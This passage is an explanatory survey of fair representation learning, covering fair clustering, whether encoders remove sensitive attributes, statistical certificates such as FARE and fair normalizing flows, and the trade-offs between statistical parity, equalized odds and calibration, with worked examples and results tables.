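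Enforcing equal shares can make such differences worse. In artificial data with a small group far from a large one, it raised the small group's average distance from 0.68 to 3.48 and lowered the large group's from 0.51 to 0.43. On census data, where men and women were more alike, the worse-off group's average distance rose by only 2%.

Abbasi and colleagues also applied their approach to polling places in a North Carolina county, where it reduced the average distance for black voters, who had been worse off. A fair representation would be unsuitable here, because a planner whose address data were independent of race could not tell where black voters live, and so could not place polling stations near them.

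Equalising cost per group, measured by actual distance, can pull centres away from a group that lives close together and could easily have one nearby, because a scattered group will be far from any centre. Comparing each group's distance with the shortest possible if the centres were chosen for that group alone avoids this, but the two measures generally lead to different centres. *UniFair* (2026) combines cost per group with a measure of how far each group lies from the boundaries between clusters, and trains an encoder on both.

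*Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) shows that both standards can reduce welfare. Its example has two equally populated regions, one where the groups live far apart and one where they live close together. If we treat the example as assigning people to schools, each person's welfare is 3 minus the distance to school, in suitable units, plus up to 3 more if the school is mixed.

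| Policy | Groups live far apart | Groups live close together | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares in every school | at most −1 | at most 5 | at most 2 |
| Lowest cost per group | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Mix only where travel is short | 2 | at least 4 | at least 3 |

They recommend maximising the welfare of the worse-off group directly. That requires knowing what people value and what will happen to each cluster, and a data owner who supplies data to many users rarely knows this. They also criticise the use of diabetes records to test balance, because differences between groups may be medically important and equal shares could hide them.

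The case for equal shares is strongest when each cluster receives a benefit or a burden, such as a loan offer. *Whither Fair Clustering?* (Deepak P, 2020) argues that even in such cases, parity in every cluster can be "needlessly constrained". If an employer sorts applications into hundreds of clusters and shortlists some of them, only the combined shortlist has to satisfy parity. A cluster with too many men could offset one with too many women if both receive the same decision. The employer could also recompute the remaining clusters after each choice.

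This works for an employer who controls the whole process, but not for a data owner who does not know which clusters a user will favour. If even one cluster has the wrong shares, a user who selects only that cluster violates parity.

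## Can hidden information about the sensitive attribute be ruled out?

Much of the evidence that an encoder has removed S comes from testing whether a probe can recover S from Z. If a probe succeeds, that proves Z still contains information about S. Failure is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a stronger probe may recover it.

### A trace that a probe can miss

Suppose a credit bureau sorts applicants into ten bands, numbered 1 to 10, and each band contains a tenth of group A and a tenth of group B. The band is therefore independent of S. But the number that the bureau releases is

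Z = band + 0.000001 × S,

where S is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. An applicant in band 7 has a Z of 7 if they belong to A and 7.000001 if they belong to B.

Logistic regression, a common probe, would find almost no trace of S, because the groups' averages differ by one millionth while the values within each group have a standard deviation of 2.9. A small neural network would probably do no better, because it would need enormous weights to amplify such a small difference. With γ = 1, the measure MMD² is below 10⁻¹². Yet guessing A when Z is a whole number and B otherwise recovers S for everyone. A bank that approved only applicants whose Z is a whole number would have a parity gap of 1.

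A bank could use the trace by accident. If it approves everyone with a Z above 5, it approves bands 6 to 10 in group A (50% of the group) but bands 5 to 10 in group B (60%).

Rounding Z to the nearest whole number removes the trace completely, and adding random noise nearly does. If the bureau adds a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 to each applicant's Z, the largest possible gap falls to about 0.000004, and hardly any applicant's Z moves closer to another band. The noise can hide the trace and still leave the bands easy to tell apart because the trace is far smaller than the useful differences between bands. The bureau must draw the noise no more than once per applicant, since a bank could average several draws to cancel it out.

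### Why fixed encoders keep such traces

This problem is hard to avoid because, as Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues point out in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, a fixed encoder that gives every record a different output removes nothing in principle. Z then contains exactly as much information about S as X does:

I(Z; S) = I(X; S).

Training can only push the two groups' values closer together, which makes S harder to find.

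Their theorem covers neural networks whose activation functions (the non-linear steps applied to each number) are one-to-one, as tanh and the sigmoid are. The proof also requires each layer's weights to give different records different outputs, which they don't always do. A layer that replaces income and savings with their sum, for example, gives the same output for 30 and 10 as for 20 and 20. Fair PCA is also a fixed function, and it removes S completely when both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. But such cases require the groups to match exactly, which training on continuous data seldom achieves. For example, two people's values of 1.37 × income + 0.82 × savings will almost never coincide.

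The theorem does not apply to rounding, which gives different records the same output, or to the activation function ReLU, which does the same by turning every negative number into zero. It also does not apply when noise is added, because X then no longer determines Z. The computer's own rounding can also remove the trace, as it would if the bureau stored Z in the 16-bit format common in machine learning, which is only precise to about 0.001 near 1.

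### An automated search for leftover information

Cerrato and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using eight methods on six data sets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose those two states because complex models predicted S much better there than linear ones did, which suggested that S would be hard to remove.

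For each combination of method and data set, they split the data at random 15 times. On each split, they tried 100 configurations of the method with no fairness penalty and kept the one that predicted the label best. They then retrained it at 11 fairness weights, from 0 to 1. This took about 225,000 model fits. To test whether the representations still contained information about S, they used automated machine learning software, which tries many kinds of models and settings, to predict S from each representation for people held out from training. This took another 110,000 fits.

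| Type of encoder | Methods | Recovery of S |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Variational fair autoencoder; Moyer and colleagues' encoder; a network with random binary units | Close to guessing at high fairness weights |
| Fixed, with rounded output | The binary network without the randomness | Close to guessing at high fairness weights |
| Fixed, with continuous output | Adversarial training; MMD matching; prototypes; a normalizing flow | Well above guessing at many or all fairness weights |

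The binary network appears twice because the researchers wanted to separate the effect of rounding from that of noise. Rounding alone was enough. The prototype method is in the last row because the software package they used returns each person's continuous output instead of drawing one prototype at random. A ReLU version of the adversarial method also failed to remove S consistently, although the theorem does not apply to it.

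The decisions gave little indication that information about S remained in a representation. All eight methods had roughly similar trade-offs between accuracy and parity, and the adversarial method did best on COMPAS even though its representation still contained such information. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when S and Y are correlated, a weak classifier will look reasonably fair because it predicts Y badly.

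The evidence that random and rounded encoders remove S is still only that probes failed to recover it, though the probing was unusually thorough. Randomness does not ensure that an encoder removes S. On Adult, for example, a probe did better than guessing at recovering sex from the output of Moyer and colleagues' random encoder. Cerrato and colleagues recommend also testing on data whose true distribution is known, where a researcher can compare a probe's result with the amount of information actually present.

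### What a finite sample can show

A certificate is an upper bound on the parity gap of every downstream model that uses Z, and it is proved to hold with a stated confidence. The largest possible gap depends on each group's exact distribution of Z, which a data owner can only estimate from a sample. The certificates below assume that the people in the sample were drawn independently from the same population as future applicants.

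Even then, some encoders are impossible to certify. Suppose Z takes K equally common values, and for each value a coin toss decides whether everyone who has it belongs to A or to B. Z then reveals S exactly, and the largest possible gap is 1. An auditor with n records learns the group for the values in the sample but can only guess for the rest. On average, the gap that the auditor finds falls short of the true one by at least

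(1 − 1/K)ⁿ,

the probability that a new applicant has a value the auditor has not seen. With 1,000 records, the shortfall is negligible for 10 values, at least 0.37 for 1,000 values and at least 0.99 for 100,000.

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, use this argument to find out which encoders an auditor can certify. The condition concerns the chi-squared information between X and Z,

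I_χ²(X; Z) = average over x and z of [p(z | x)/p(z) − 1]²,

where p(z | x) is the distribution of Z for a person with record x, and p(z) is the distribution in the whole population. The average treats x and z as independent draws. For a fixed encoder with K values, it equals K − 1. If it can be infinite, then for any auditing method there is some population in which the method misses almost everything. Ordinary mutual information does not give the same result, because it can be finite when the chi-squared version is infinite.

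Gitiaux and Rangwala proved that finite chi-squared information is necessary for fixed encoders, and they conjecture that it is for random ones too. They also proved that it is sufficient. Adding normal noise to the encoder's output keeps it finite. If L is the greatest length that the output can have before the noise, and σ is the noise's standard deviation, the auditor's expected shortfall is at most

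2 · exp(L²/2σ²) · (1/√n_A + 1/√n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people sampled from each group. With 10,000 people from each, this is 0.07 when L equals σ and 0.30 when L is twice σ. When L is four times σ, it is above 100, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. In one of their experiments on Adult, σ was only 0.015. At that level, the formula gives a useful limit only if every output is shorter than about 0.04.

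The formula also limits the average shortfall over many possible samples, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a data owner's particular sample. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection and adds that L is computationally hard to calculate for a neural network. An owner could avoid the second problem by capping the encoder's output.

In practice, the noise still made auditing much more reliable. Gitiaux and Rangwala compared their method with two kinds of adversarial training on two artificial data sets. The first contains points on two rolled-up sheets, and S is the sheet a point lies on. The second contains simple images, and S is the shape in the image. For each method, the table shows the gap its own auditor found and the gap a new model reached afterwards.

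| Data | Training method | Auditor's gap | New model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled sheets | Adversary with cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Rolled sheets | Adversary with group averages | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Rolled sheets | Added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Images | Adversary with cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Images | Adversary with group averages | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Images | Added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

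Both adversaries' results suggested that the encoder had removed S almost completely, but a new model could recover most of it from the rolled sheets. The auditor's figures for the noisy encoder were much more accurate but still too low, so they were estimates, not upper bounds. On the rolled sheets, the noise also destroyed much of the useful information, raising the reconstruction error from below 0.1 to 1.19.

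### Calculating the best adversary

The best possible adversary guesses whichever group has the higher density at a person's value of Z. With an ordinary neural network, that density is too hard to calculate, because many records can lead to the same Z. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, solve this problem with normalizing flows, which are networks that can be run backwards. If p_s is the density of records in group s, and f_s is that group's flow, the density of Z is given by

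log p_Z,s(z) = log p_s(f_s⁻¹(z)) + log |det ∂f_s⁻¹(z)/∂z|.

The first term is the density of the record that z came from. The second corrects for how the flow stretches or compresses the space around it.

For exam scores that follow N(60, 10²) in group A and N(50, 5²) in group B, two very simple flows are

f_A(x) = (x − 60)/10 and f_B(x) = (x − 50)/5.

Both groups' outputs then follow N(0, 1), so even the best adversary can only guess a student's group. Each flow is one-to-one, but the theorem about fixed encoders does not apply because a student in A and a student in B with different scores can have the same Z. The drawback is that the data owner must know each new applicant's group.

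Real flows have many layers, and training adjusts them to bring the two densities together, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, while keeping Z useful for predicting Y. To calculate the certificate, the owner draws records from each group's density, encodes them, and compares how often the best adversary guesses A in the two groups. About 22,000 draws per group are enough to limit the sampling error to 0.02 with 95% confidence.

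Categorical data has an exact solution that needs no training. Suppose three types of record make up 50%, 30% and 20% of group A, but 20%, 45% and 35% of group B. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.30. If the encoder gives the most common type in each group the same Z, and does the same for the second and third most common, the shares of the three Z values are 50%, 30% and 20% in group A and 45%, 35% and 20% in group B. The distance falls to 0.05, the lowest that any one-to-one recoding can reach. This matching may pair people who would repay with people who would default, so Balunović and colleagues also offer a version that matches records only within each predicted label.

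On the Adult dataset, they compared their method with three adversarial ones. They attacked each adversarial encoder first with the kind of model used in its training, then with a larger network or simple preprocessing of Z.

| Method | Accuracy in predicting income | Recovery of sex: adversary from training | Recovery of sex: stronger attack | Upper bound for any adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
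| Adversarial forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| Roy and Boddeti | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
| Madras and colleagues | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | Not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

Roy and Boddeti's encoder hid the sensitive attribute perfectly from its own adversary but failed badly against the stronger attack. The bound for the flows weights both groups equally, so an adversary accuracy of 61.1% corresponds to a parity gap of at most 2 × 0.611 − 1 = 0.22.

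This certificate is only as accurate as the density estimates. If each group's estimated density is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the true one, the true largest gap exceeds the calculated one by at most ε. But ε usually can't be calculated for real data, and the error can be large. Suppose half of group B scored exactly 45 and the other half exactly 55. If B's density were estimated as a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, the mean and spread would be right, and the flows above would give a certificate of zero. But a bank that approved only students with a Z of −1 or 1 would accept everyone in B and almost no one in A.

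Balunović and colleagues found that adversaries trained on real data stayed within the paper's bounds, which is reassuring but again relies on probes. They suggest that regulators could set standards for density estimation.

### Counting people in cells

Jovanović and colleagues avoid density estimation by allowing Z only a finite number of values. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are older than 24. Everyone who ends up in the same cell of the tree gets the same Z. The algorithm chooses each question to minimise

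(1 − γ) · G_Y + γ · (0.5 − G_S),

where G is 2p(1 − p) and p is the share of a cell's members with a positive label (for G_Y) or in one of the groups (for G_S). The first term favours cells whose members have the same label, and the second favours cells with equal numbers from each group. When the groups differ in size, parity instead requires every cell to match the population shares. This may make the tree less fair than it could be, but it does not affect the certificate, which holds for any tree.

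With a finite number of cells, the best adversary's balanced accuracy, which is one minus its balanced error rate, is

Σ p_i · max[q_i(A)/(2π_A), q_i(B)/(2π_B)].

Here p_i is the share of all people in cell i, q_i(A) and q_i(B) are the groups' shares of that cell, and π_A and π_B are their shares of the population. The largest possible parity gap is twice this accuracy minus 1. The data owner knows none of these quantities exactly, but can replace them with limits from confidence intervals.

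Suppose a tree has two cells and the owner has three separate samples of 10,000 people. For simplicity, all three samples have the same counts.

| Cell | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 4,400 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Cell 1 contains 60% of A and 50% of B, so the largest gap in the sample is 0.10. The certificate allows for chance in three steps:

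1. The first sample gives limits for the population shares. With 99.5% confidence, π_A is at least 0.586 and π_B at least 0.386, so 1/(2π_A) is at most 0.853 and 1/(2π_B) at most 1.294.
2. The second sample gives limits for the make-up of the cells. With 96% confidence, A's share of cell 1 is at most 0.658 and B's share of cell 2 is at most 0.472. Multiplying by the figures from the first step gives 0.561 for cell 1 and 0.611 for cell 2. The products for the other group in each cell are smaller.
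3. The third sample shows how many people are in each cell. The weighted average is 0.56 × 0.561 + 0.44 × 0.611 = 0.583. A further allowance of 0.001, at 99.5% confidence, covers sampling error in the weights.

The certificate is 2 × 0.584 − 1, or about 0.17. The chances of error in the three steps add up to 5%, so with 95% confidence no bank that uses only these cells can have a larger gap. With 100 times as many people in each sample, the certificate would fall to 0.107.

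The first two steps use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for any sample size. If m of n people belong to a group, the upper limit for the group's share is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters m + 1 and n − m. The calculation uses only people's cells and groups, so it would also apply to the version of the prototype encoder that draws one prototype at random for each person.

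More cells preserve more information about each person but leave fewer people in each cell, which widens the intervals. The next table shows this for census data on about 184,000 Californians, with sex as S and income as the label. Jovanović and colleagues tested settings that favoured fairness and settings that favoured accuracy.

| Maximum cells | Fair: accuracy | Fair: observed gap | Fair: certificate | Accurate: accuracy | Accurate: observed gap | Accurate: certificate |
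|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The observed gaps come from ordinary classifiers. A hostile bank could produce larger ones, which explains part of the difference between the observed gaps and the certificate. On a set of health records, with age as S, one classifier had a gap of 0.26 and the certificate was 0.39. The researchers then trained 24 more models of different kinds on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had much larger gaps than the first classifier, but no gap exceeded the certificate.

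The method is also fast, taking three seconds on the Californian data, while the competing methods took between 19 minutes and an hour. But even the most accurate trees were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier trained on the original data.

FARE makes the weakest assumptions of these methods. It assumes that the samples are independent and that the owner did not use the second and third samples to build the tree. But if an owner calculates certificates for 100 trees and publishes only the lowest, the chance that that certificate is wrong can be much higher than 5%.

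### Choosing the threshold in advance

With FARE, the owner builds an encoder and then finds out what limit it can certify. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reverses the order. In this method, called FRG, the user first chooses the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of error, δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

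1. It splits the data, using 90% to train an encoder and keeping 10% for a test.
2. It trains a variational autoencoder to reconstruct people's records as well as possible, subject to the condition that the encoder seems likely to pass the test. To allow for overfitting, it inflates the confidence interval at this stage, by a factor of two in the main experiments.
3. It freezes the encoder and trains an adversary to predict S from Z, still using only the 90%.
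4. It applies the adversary to pairs of people from the remaining 10%, one from each group, and calculates a confidence interval for the difference in how often the adversary guesses A.
5. If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, it returns the encoder. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and the adversary guesses A for 52% of the people in A and 48% of those in B. With δ = 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.077. The encoder passes if the user set ε to 0.08 but fails if they set it to 0.04. After a failure, the algorithm does not try another encoder on the same test data, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

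Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult (41,000 people, with sex as S), health records (55,000, also with sex as S) and Californian census data (195,000, with marital status, in five categories, as S). They set δ at 0.1, and ε between 0.04 and 0.16 for sex and between 0.16 and 0.48 for marital status. For each setting, they trained FRG and six other methods on 20 random training sets, then measured parity gaps on new people, both for ordinary tasks and for a model trained to predict S.

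FRG stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most other methods exceeded the threshold more often, especially when it was strict, even where they had met it on validation data. FARE also kept to the thresholds, but its certificates were often several times larger than the ε the user wanted, and its predictions tended to be less accurate. However, 20 runs are a small test of a 10% error rate. A method that failed 20% of the time would still have two or fewer failures in 20 runs about one time in five.

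The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unfair encoder, counting "No Solution Found" as a success. It does not limit the share of returned encoders that are unfair. If every encoder the algorithm trained were unfair, up to 10% could still pass the test, and every encoder it returned would then be unfair. This was not a serious concern in the experiments, where the algorithm nearly always returned an encoder.

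FRG makes stronger assumptions than FARE. FRG's confidence interval uses Student's t-test, which is reliable only if there are enough pairs for the average difference to be approximately normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid that assumption, but in the example it would widen the margin of error from 0.037 to 0.077, and Luo and colleagues found it too conservative for their data.

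More seriously, the guarantee holds only for the best possible adversary, and a trained one may fall short. For example, when one group is much larger than the other, an adversary trained for ordinary accuracy may predict the larger group for everyone. Its predictions would be the same for both groups, so the encoder would pass at any threshold, even if a bank could produce a large gap. The trace of one millionth could also pass if the adversary was too weak to find it.

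Strict requirements can leave very little useful information in Z. On Adult, Luo and colleagues also tried an ε of 0.035 with a δ of 0.01. They scored usefulness by how well a classifier ranked people by income, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they inflated the interval during training by a factor of 1.5 or less, the algorithm never found a solution. With a factor of 2, it always found one, but the score was only 0.59. With a factor of 2.25 or more, the algorithm returned encoders that passed every time, but the score was 0.50.

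## What does statistical parity cost when the groups' base rates differ?

At its strictest settings, FRG sometimes returned encoders whose output was useless for predicting income. A better method might lose less accuracy, but any encoder that guarantees parity must lose some when the groups' base rates differ, because a perfect predictor would violate parity.

### The smallest possible error

Zhao and Gordon proved that, under parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates. Let b_A and b_B be the base rates, e_A and e_B the error rates (the share of each group that receives a wrong decision), and r the approval rate that both groups share.

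In any group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate only through mistakes. Approving someone who would default pushes it up, and refusing someone who would repay pushes it down. The error rate is therefore at least |b_A − r| in group A and |r − b_B| in group B. Adding these gives

e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − r| + |r − b_B| ≥ |b_A − b_B|.

In the loan example, where the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the two groups' error rates under statistical parity must sum to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A lender who knew exactly which applicants would repay could reach the minimum sum of 0.2 in several ways.

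| Approval rate in both groups | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Sum of error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 120 (20%) | 0 | 0.20 | 12% |
| 50% | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 0.20 | 10% |
| 60% | 0 | 80 (20%) | 0.20 | 8% |

At a 50% approval rate, for instance, the lender refuses 60 members of A who would repay and approves 40 members of B who would default.

The policy in the last row has the best overall accuracy because all its mistakes fall in the smaller group. If B made up only 1% of applicants, the same policy would be right for 99.8% of applicants and still wrong for one in five members of B. In this example, the mistakes are loans to people who will default, but if B had the higher base rate, the policy would instead refuse people who would repay.

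The theorem bounds the total error, not the increase that parity causes. A lender who has only the score from the original example makes at least 184 mistakes per 1,000 applicants without any fairness requirement. Under parity, the minimum is 200, which the lender reaches by approving the upper half of each group. Parity adds 16 mistakes for this lender, compared with 80 for a lender with perfect foresight. The increase is smaller because half of the 60 members of B who score 0.5 would repay, so approving them leads to no more mistakes than rejecting them. The increase comes entirely from approving 20 more people, who score 0.1.

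If the lender allows a parity gap of Δ, the lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates falls to |b_A − b_B| − Δ. Zhao and Gordon tested how errors grow by training a neural network on the Adult dataset, where 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. They added an adversary that tries to recover sex from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight in training.

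| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Most of the gap disappeared while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap. The theorem doesn't explain these drops in accuracy, because the ordinary network's error rates already added up to more than the bound of 0.197.

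The cost is highest when group membership almost determines the label. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S),

where H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once S is known. If S determines Y, this uncertainty is zero, so an encoder that removes S leaves nothing with which to predict Y. The researchers tested this extreme case with photographs of faces, using training data in which every woman was blond and no man was. They then tried to predict blond hair in a balanced test set. Six methods for removing information about sex scored between 63% and 67%, about the same as an ordinary network's 66%, and they removed almost none of the information.

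### Does parity equalise the error rates?

Zhao and Gordon also proved a more positive result. Let h_A and h_B be the most accurate rules for predicting Y from Z in each group, and let n_A and n_B be the error rates of those rules. For any yes-or-no decision based on Z,

|e_A − e_B| ≤ n_A + n_B + D_tv(p_A, p_B) + d,

where d is the share of people for whom h_A and h_B disagree, measured in whichever group makes it smaller. An encoder that makes Z independent of S removes the total variation distance. If the same rule is also best for both groups and makes no mistakes, the groups' error rates must be equal.

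However, the base rates must also be equal in that ideal case, because Z determines Y and both groups have the same mix of Z. When Z is independent of the group, base rates can differ only if the two best rules disagree or make mistakes. The right-hand side is therefore at least the difference in base rates, so in the loan example the bound cannot guarantee that error rates differ by less than 0.20.

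Error rates can still be equal. A lender that approves the upper half of each group misclassifies 20% of both A and B. In the Adult experiment, though, the difference between men's and women's error rates stayed between 0.106 and 0.116 at every weight.

### Why parity conflicts with equalized odds and calibration

Under equalized odds, as explained for FairTFM, the parity gap equals |b_A − b_B| · |TPR − FPR|, where b_A and b_B are the groups' base rates and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If the base rates differ, the gap is zero only when TPR equals FPR. The decision is then useless as a prediction, because people who would repay a loan are no more likely to get one than people who would default. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* shows the same result geometrically. Under parity, the possible pairs of TPR and FPR form a line for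 each group, and the two lines cross only where TPR equals FPR.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) calculates the cost of approaching parity while keeping equalized odds. If p is the base rate in the whole population, then

overall error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) · (1 − parity gap / |b_A − b_B|).

In the loan example, p is 0.52. A lender that satisfies equalized odds and has a parity gap of 0.10 must be wrong about at least 24% of applicants. It reaches that minimum by approving everyone who would repay and half of those who would default. With a gap of zero, the minimum is 48%, the same as approving everyone. The lender with perfect foresight was wrong about only 8% of applicants when it had to satisfy parity alone.

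A useful decision that satisfies parity must therefore violate equalized odds. The lender that approves the upper half of each group approves 75% of the people in A who would repay and 87.5% of those in B. It also approves 12.5% of the people in A who would default and 25% of those in B.

Calibration by group fails for a simpler reason. A score that depends only on an independent Z has the same average in both groups. If the score is also calibrated by group, its average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the base rates must be equal.

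In the example, 82% of the people in the upper halves would repay, so a bank that sees only Z would give them a score of 0.82. The true repayment rates are 90% for A and 70% for B. Averaged over everyone in each group, the bank's scores are 0.08 too low for A and 0.12 too high for B, and these errors add up to the difference in base rates.

### Tests on census records and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues measured these conflicts on the five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks mentioned earlier. In the tabular data, they equalised the base rates, left them unchanged, or removed half or three quarters of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate. They hid S with Balunović and colleagues' fair normalizing flows, at several strengths and with three random seeds. This took 1,800 runs on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays.

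The table compares ordinary models with the flows at their strongest setting, after the researchers removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. The ranking score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Task | Difference in base rates (approx.) | Ranking score | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
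| Adult (income) | 0.25 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.42 | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.54 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.13 | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.30 | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| X-ray: oedema | 0.10 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
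| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.08 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high-level occupation. The ordinary model nearly satisfied equalized odds. The flows achieved parity but lost this property, and calibration by group also got worse. The ordinary model's scores were on average about 0.12 too high for women and 0.10 too low for men. With the flows, both errors grew to about 0.22. Their sum, about 0.44, is close to the difference in base rates, as the argument about average scores predicts. No model in the study had a sum of error rates below the lower bound.

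On the Dutch data, making the whole representation independent of sex lowered the ranking score to 0.71, while making only the final score independent lowered it to 0.81. More than half of the loss in the first case therefore came from hiding sex in everything that a downstream model might use, rather than from parity in one decision. With only the final score made independent, the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26.

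The results also depend on the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. The table uses the cut-off that best separated positive from negative examples in validation data. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead, the flows increased the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22. On Adult, they reduced it from 0.39 to 0.06, but largely because the model then predicted a high income for very few people.

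In the X-ray results, by contrast, removing most of the information about patients' sex hardly affected the ranking score and halved, or nearly halved, the equalized-odds gap. One reason is that the base rates were close. Another is that the ordinary models' decisions differed between the sexes by more than the disease rates did. For oedema, the ordinary parity gap was 0.15 but the base rates differed by only 0.10, so part of the gap was excess that could be removed.

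Partial removal worked even better by this measure. At a medium strength, the flows reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.02 for oedema and 0.01 for an enlarged heart, with parity gaps of 0.07 and 0.05. Increasing the strength to reach near-parity raised the equalized-odds gap to about 0.05 on both tasks, and the best probes could still partly recover sex. Calibration by group worsened on both tasks.

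### Independence within each label class

Parikh and colleagues recommend requiring Z to be independent of S among people with the same label, which is the condition in FairTFM's definition of fairness. Z must then have the same distribution in A and B among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default.

This condition leads to equalized odds instead of parity, and it does not require mistakes. An encoder that released the true label would satisfy it, and a bank could approve exactly the people who would repay.

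In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) trained such an encoder with two adversaries, one for each label. They proved that the parity gap of any decision based on a perfectly aligned Z is at most the difference in base rates, so the groups' approval rates would differ no more than under perfect predictions. In their experiments, the method was the most accurate of the fair representation methods on balanced data. On imbalanced data, it was the only method to equalise the groups' error rates, but its accuracy fell.

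In Parikh and colleagues' main comparison, requiring independence within each class lowered the ranking score by at most 0.03. On the Dutch data, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap fell only from 0.30 to 0.27. On the two X-ray tasks, the equalized-odds gaps fell to 0.02 and 0.01.

The tabular results are less certain than they look, because the results for individual random seeds in the paper's appendix are less favourable than the main table's averages for the same setting. For Adult, the equalized-odds gap is 0.08 in the main table but 0.41 to 0.48 in the appendix, which is worse than the ordinary model's 0.28. On the Dutch and Taiwanese data, the appendix shows almost no improvement over ordinary models.

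Besides not giving parity, the condition has costs of its own, even when an encoder satisfies it exactly:

- It conflicts with calibration by group. Suppose a value of Z is equally common among people who would repay and people who would default. Someone in A with that value has a 60% chance of repaying, and someone in B a 40% chance, because the value leaves the base rates unchanged. A score based on Z alone cannot be right for both.
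- It can hide real differences within a class. If the patients with a disease are more severely ill in one group than in the other, the encoder has to give the same Z to patients with different severities. A doctor who reads severity from Z would then misjudge some of them.
- It requires the label. A credit bureau that does not know what its customers will predict cannot align the groups within each class, and an encoder trained on repayment need not give equalized odds for predictions of insurance claims.

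### Can removing S be harmless?

The X-ray results suggest that hiding S can reduce performance very little. But in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved that, in an idealised setting, hiding S cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data.

They divide the features of an image into those that the disease causes, such as a skin lesion, and those that the sensitive attribute causes, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. Removal is effective if an ordinary model would have encoded information about S and the fair representation contains none. It is harmless if the representation keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label in the test data. The proof has three steps:

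1. A representation that is independent of S can depend only on the disease features.
2. An ordinary model is assumed to keep only useful information. If removal is effective, the attribute's features must therefore have helped to predict the label in the training data.
3. If removal is harmless, those features must not help to predict the label in the test data, because the fair representation does without them.

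The second and third steps contradict each other if the two sets of data have the same distribution.

The assumption about ordinary models is the weak point. Parikh and colleagues' X-ray networks encoded sex almost perfectly, yet most of that information could be removed with little loss. Real networks evidently encode more information than their task requires, so removing the surplus can be effective and nearly harmless. The theorem also doesn't quantify the harm, which may be small.

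Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, covering 11 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute. When the training and test data came from the same source, an adversarial method for removing S either reduced accuracy or left it unchanged for each group in all 11 combinations.

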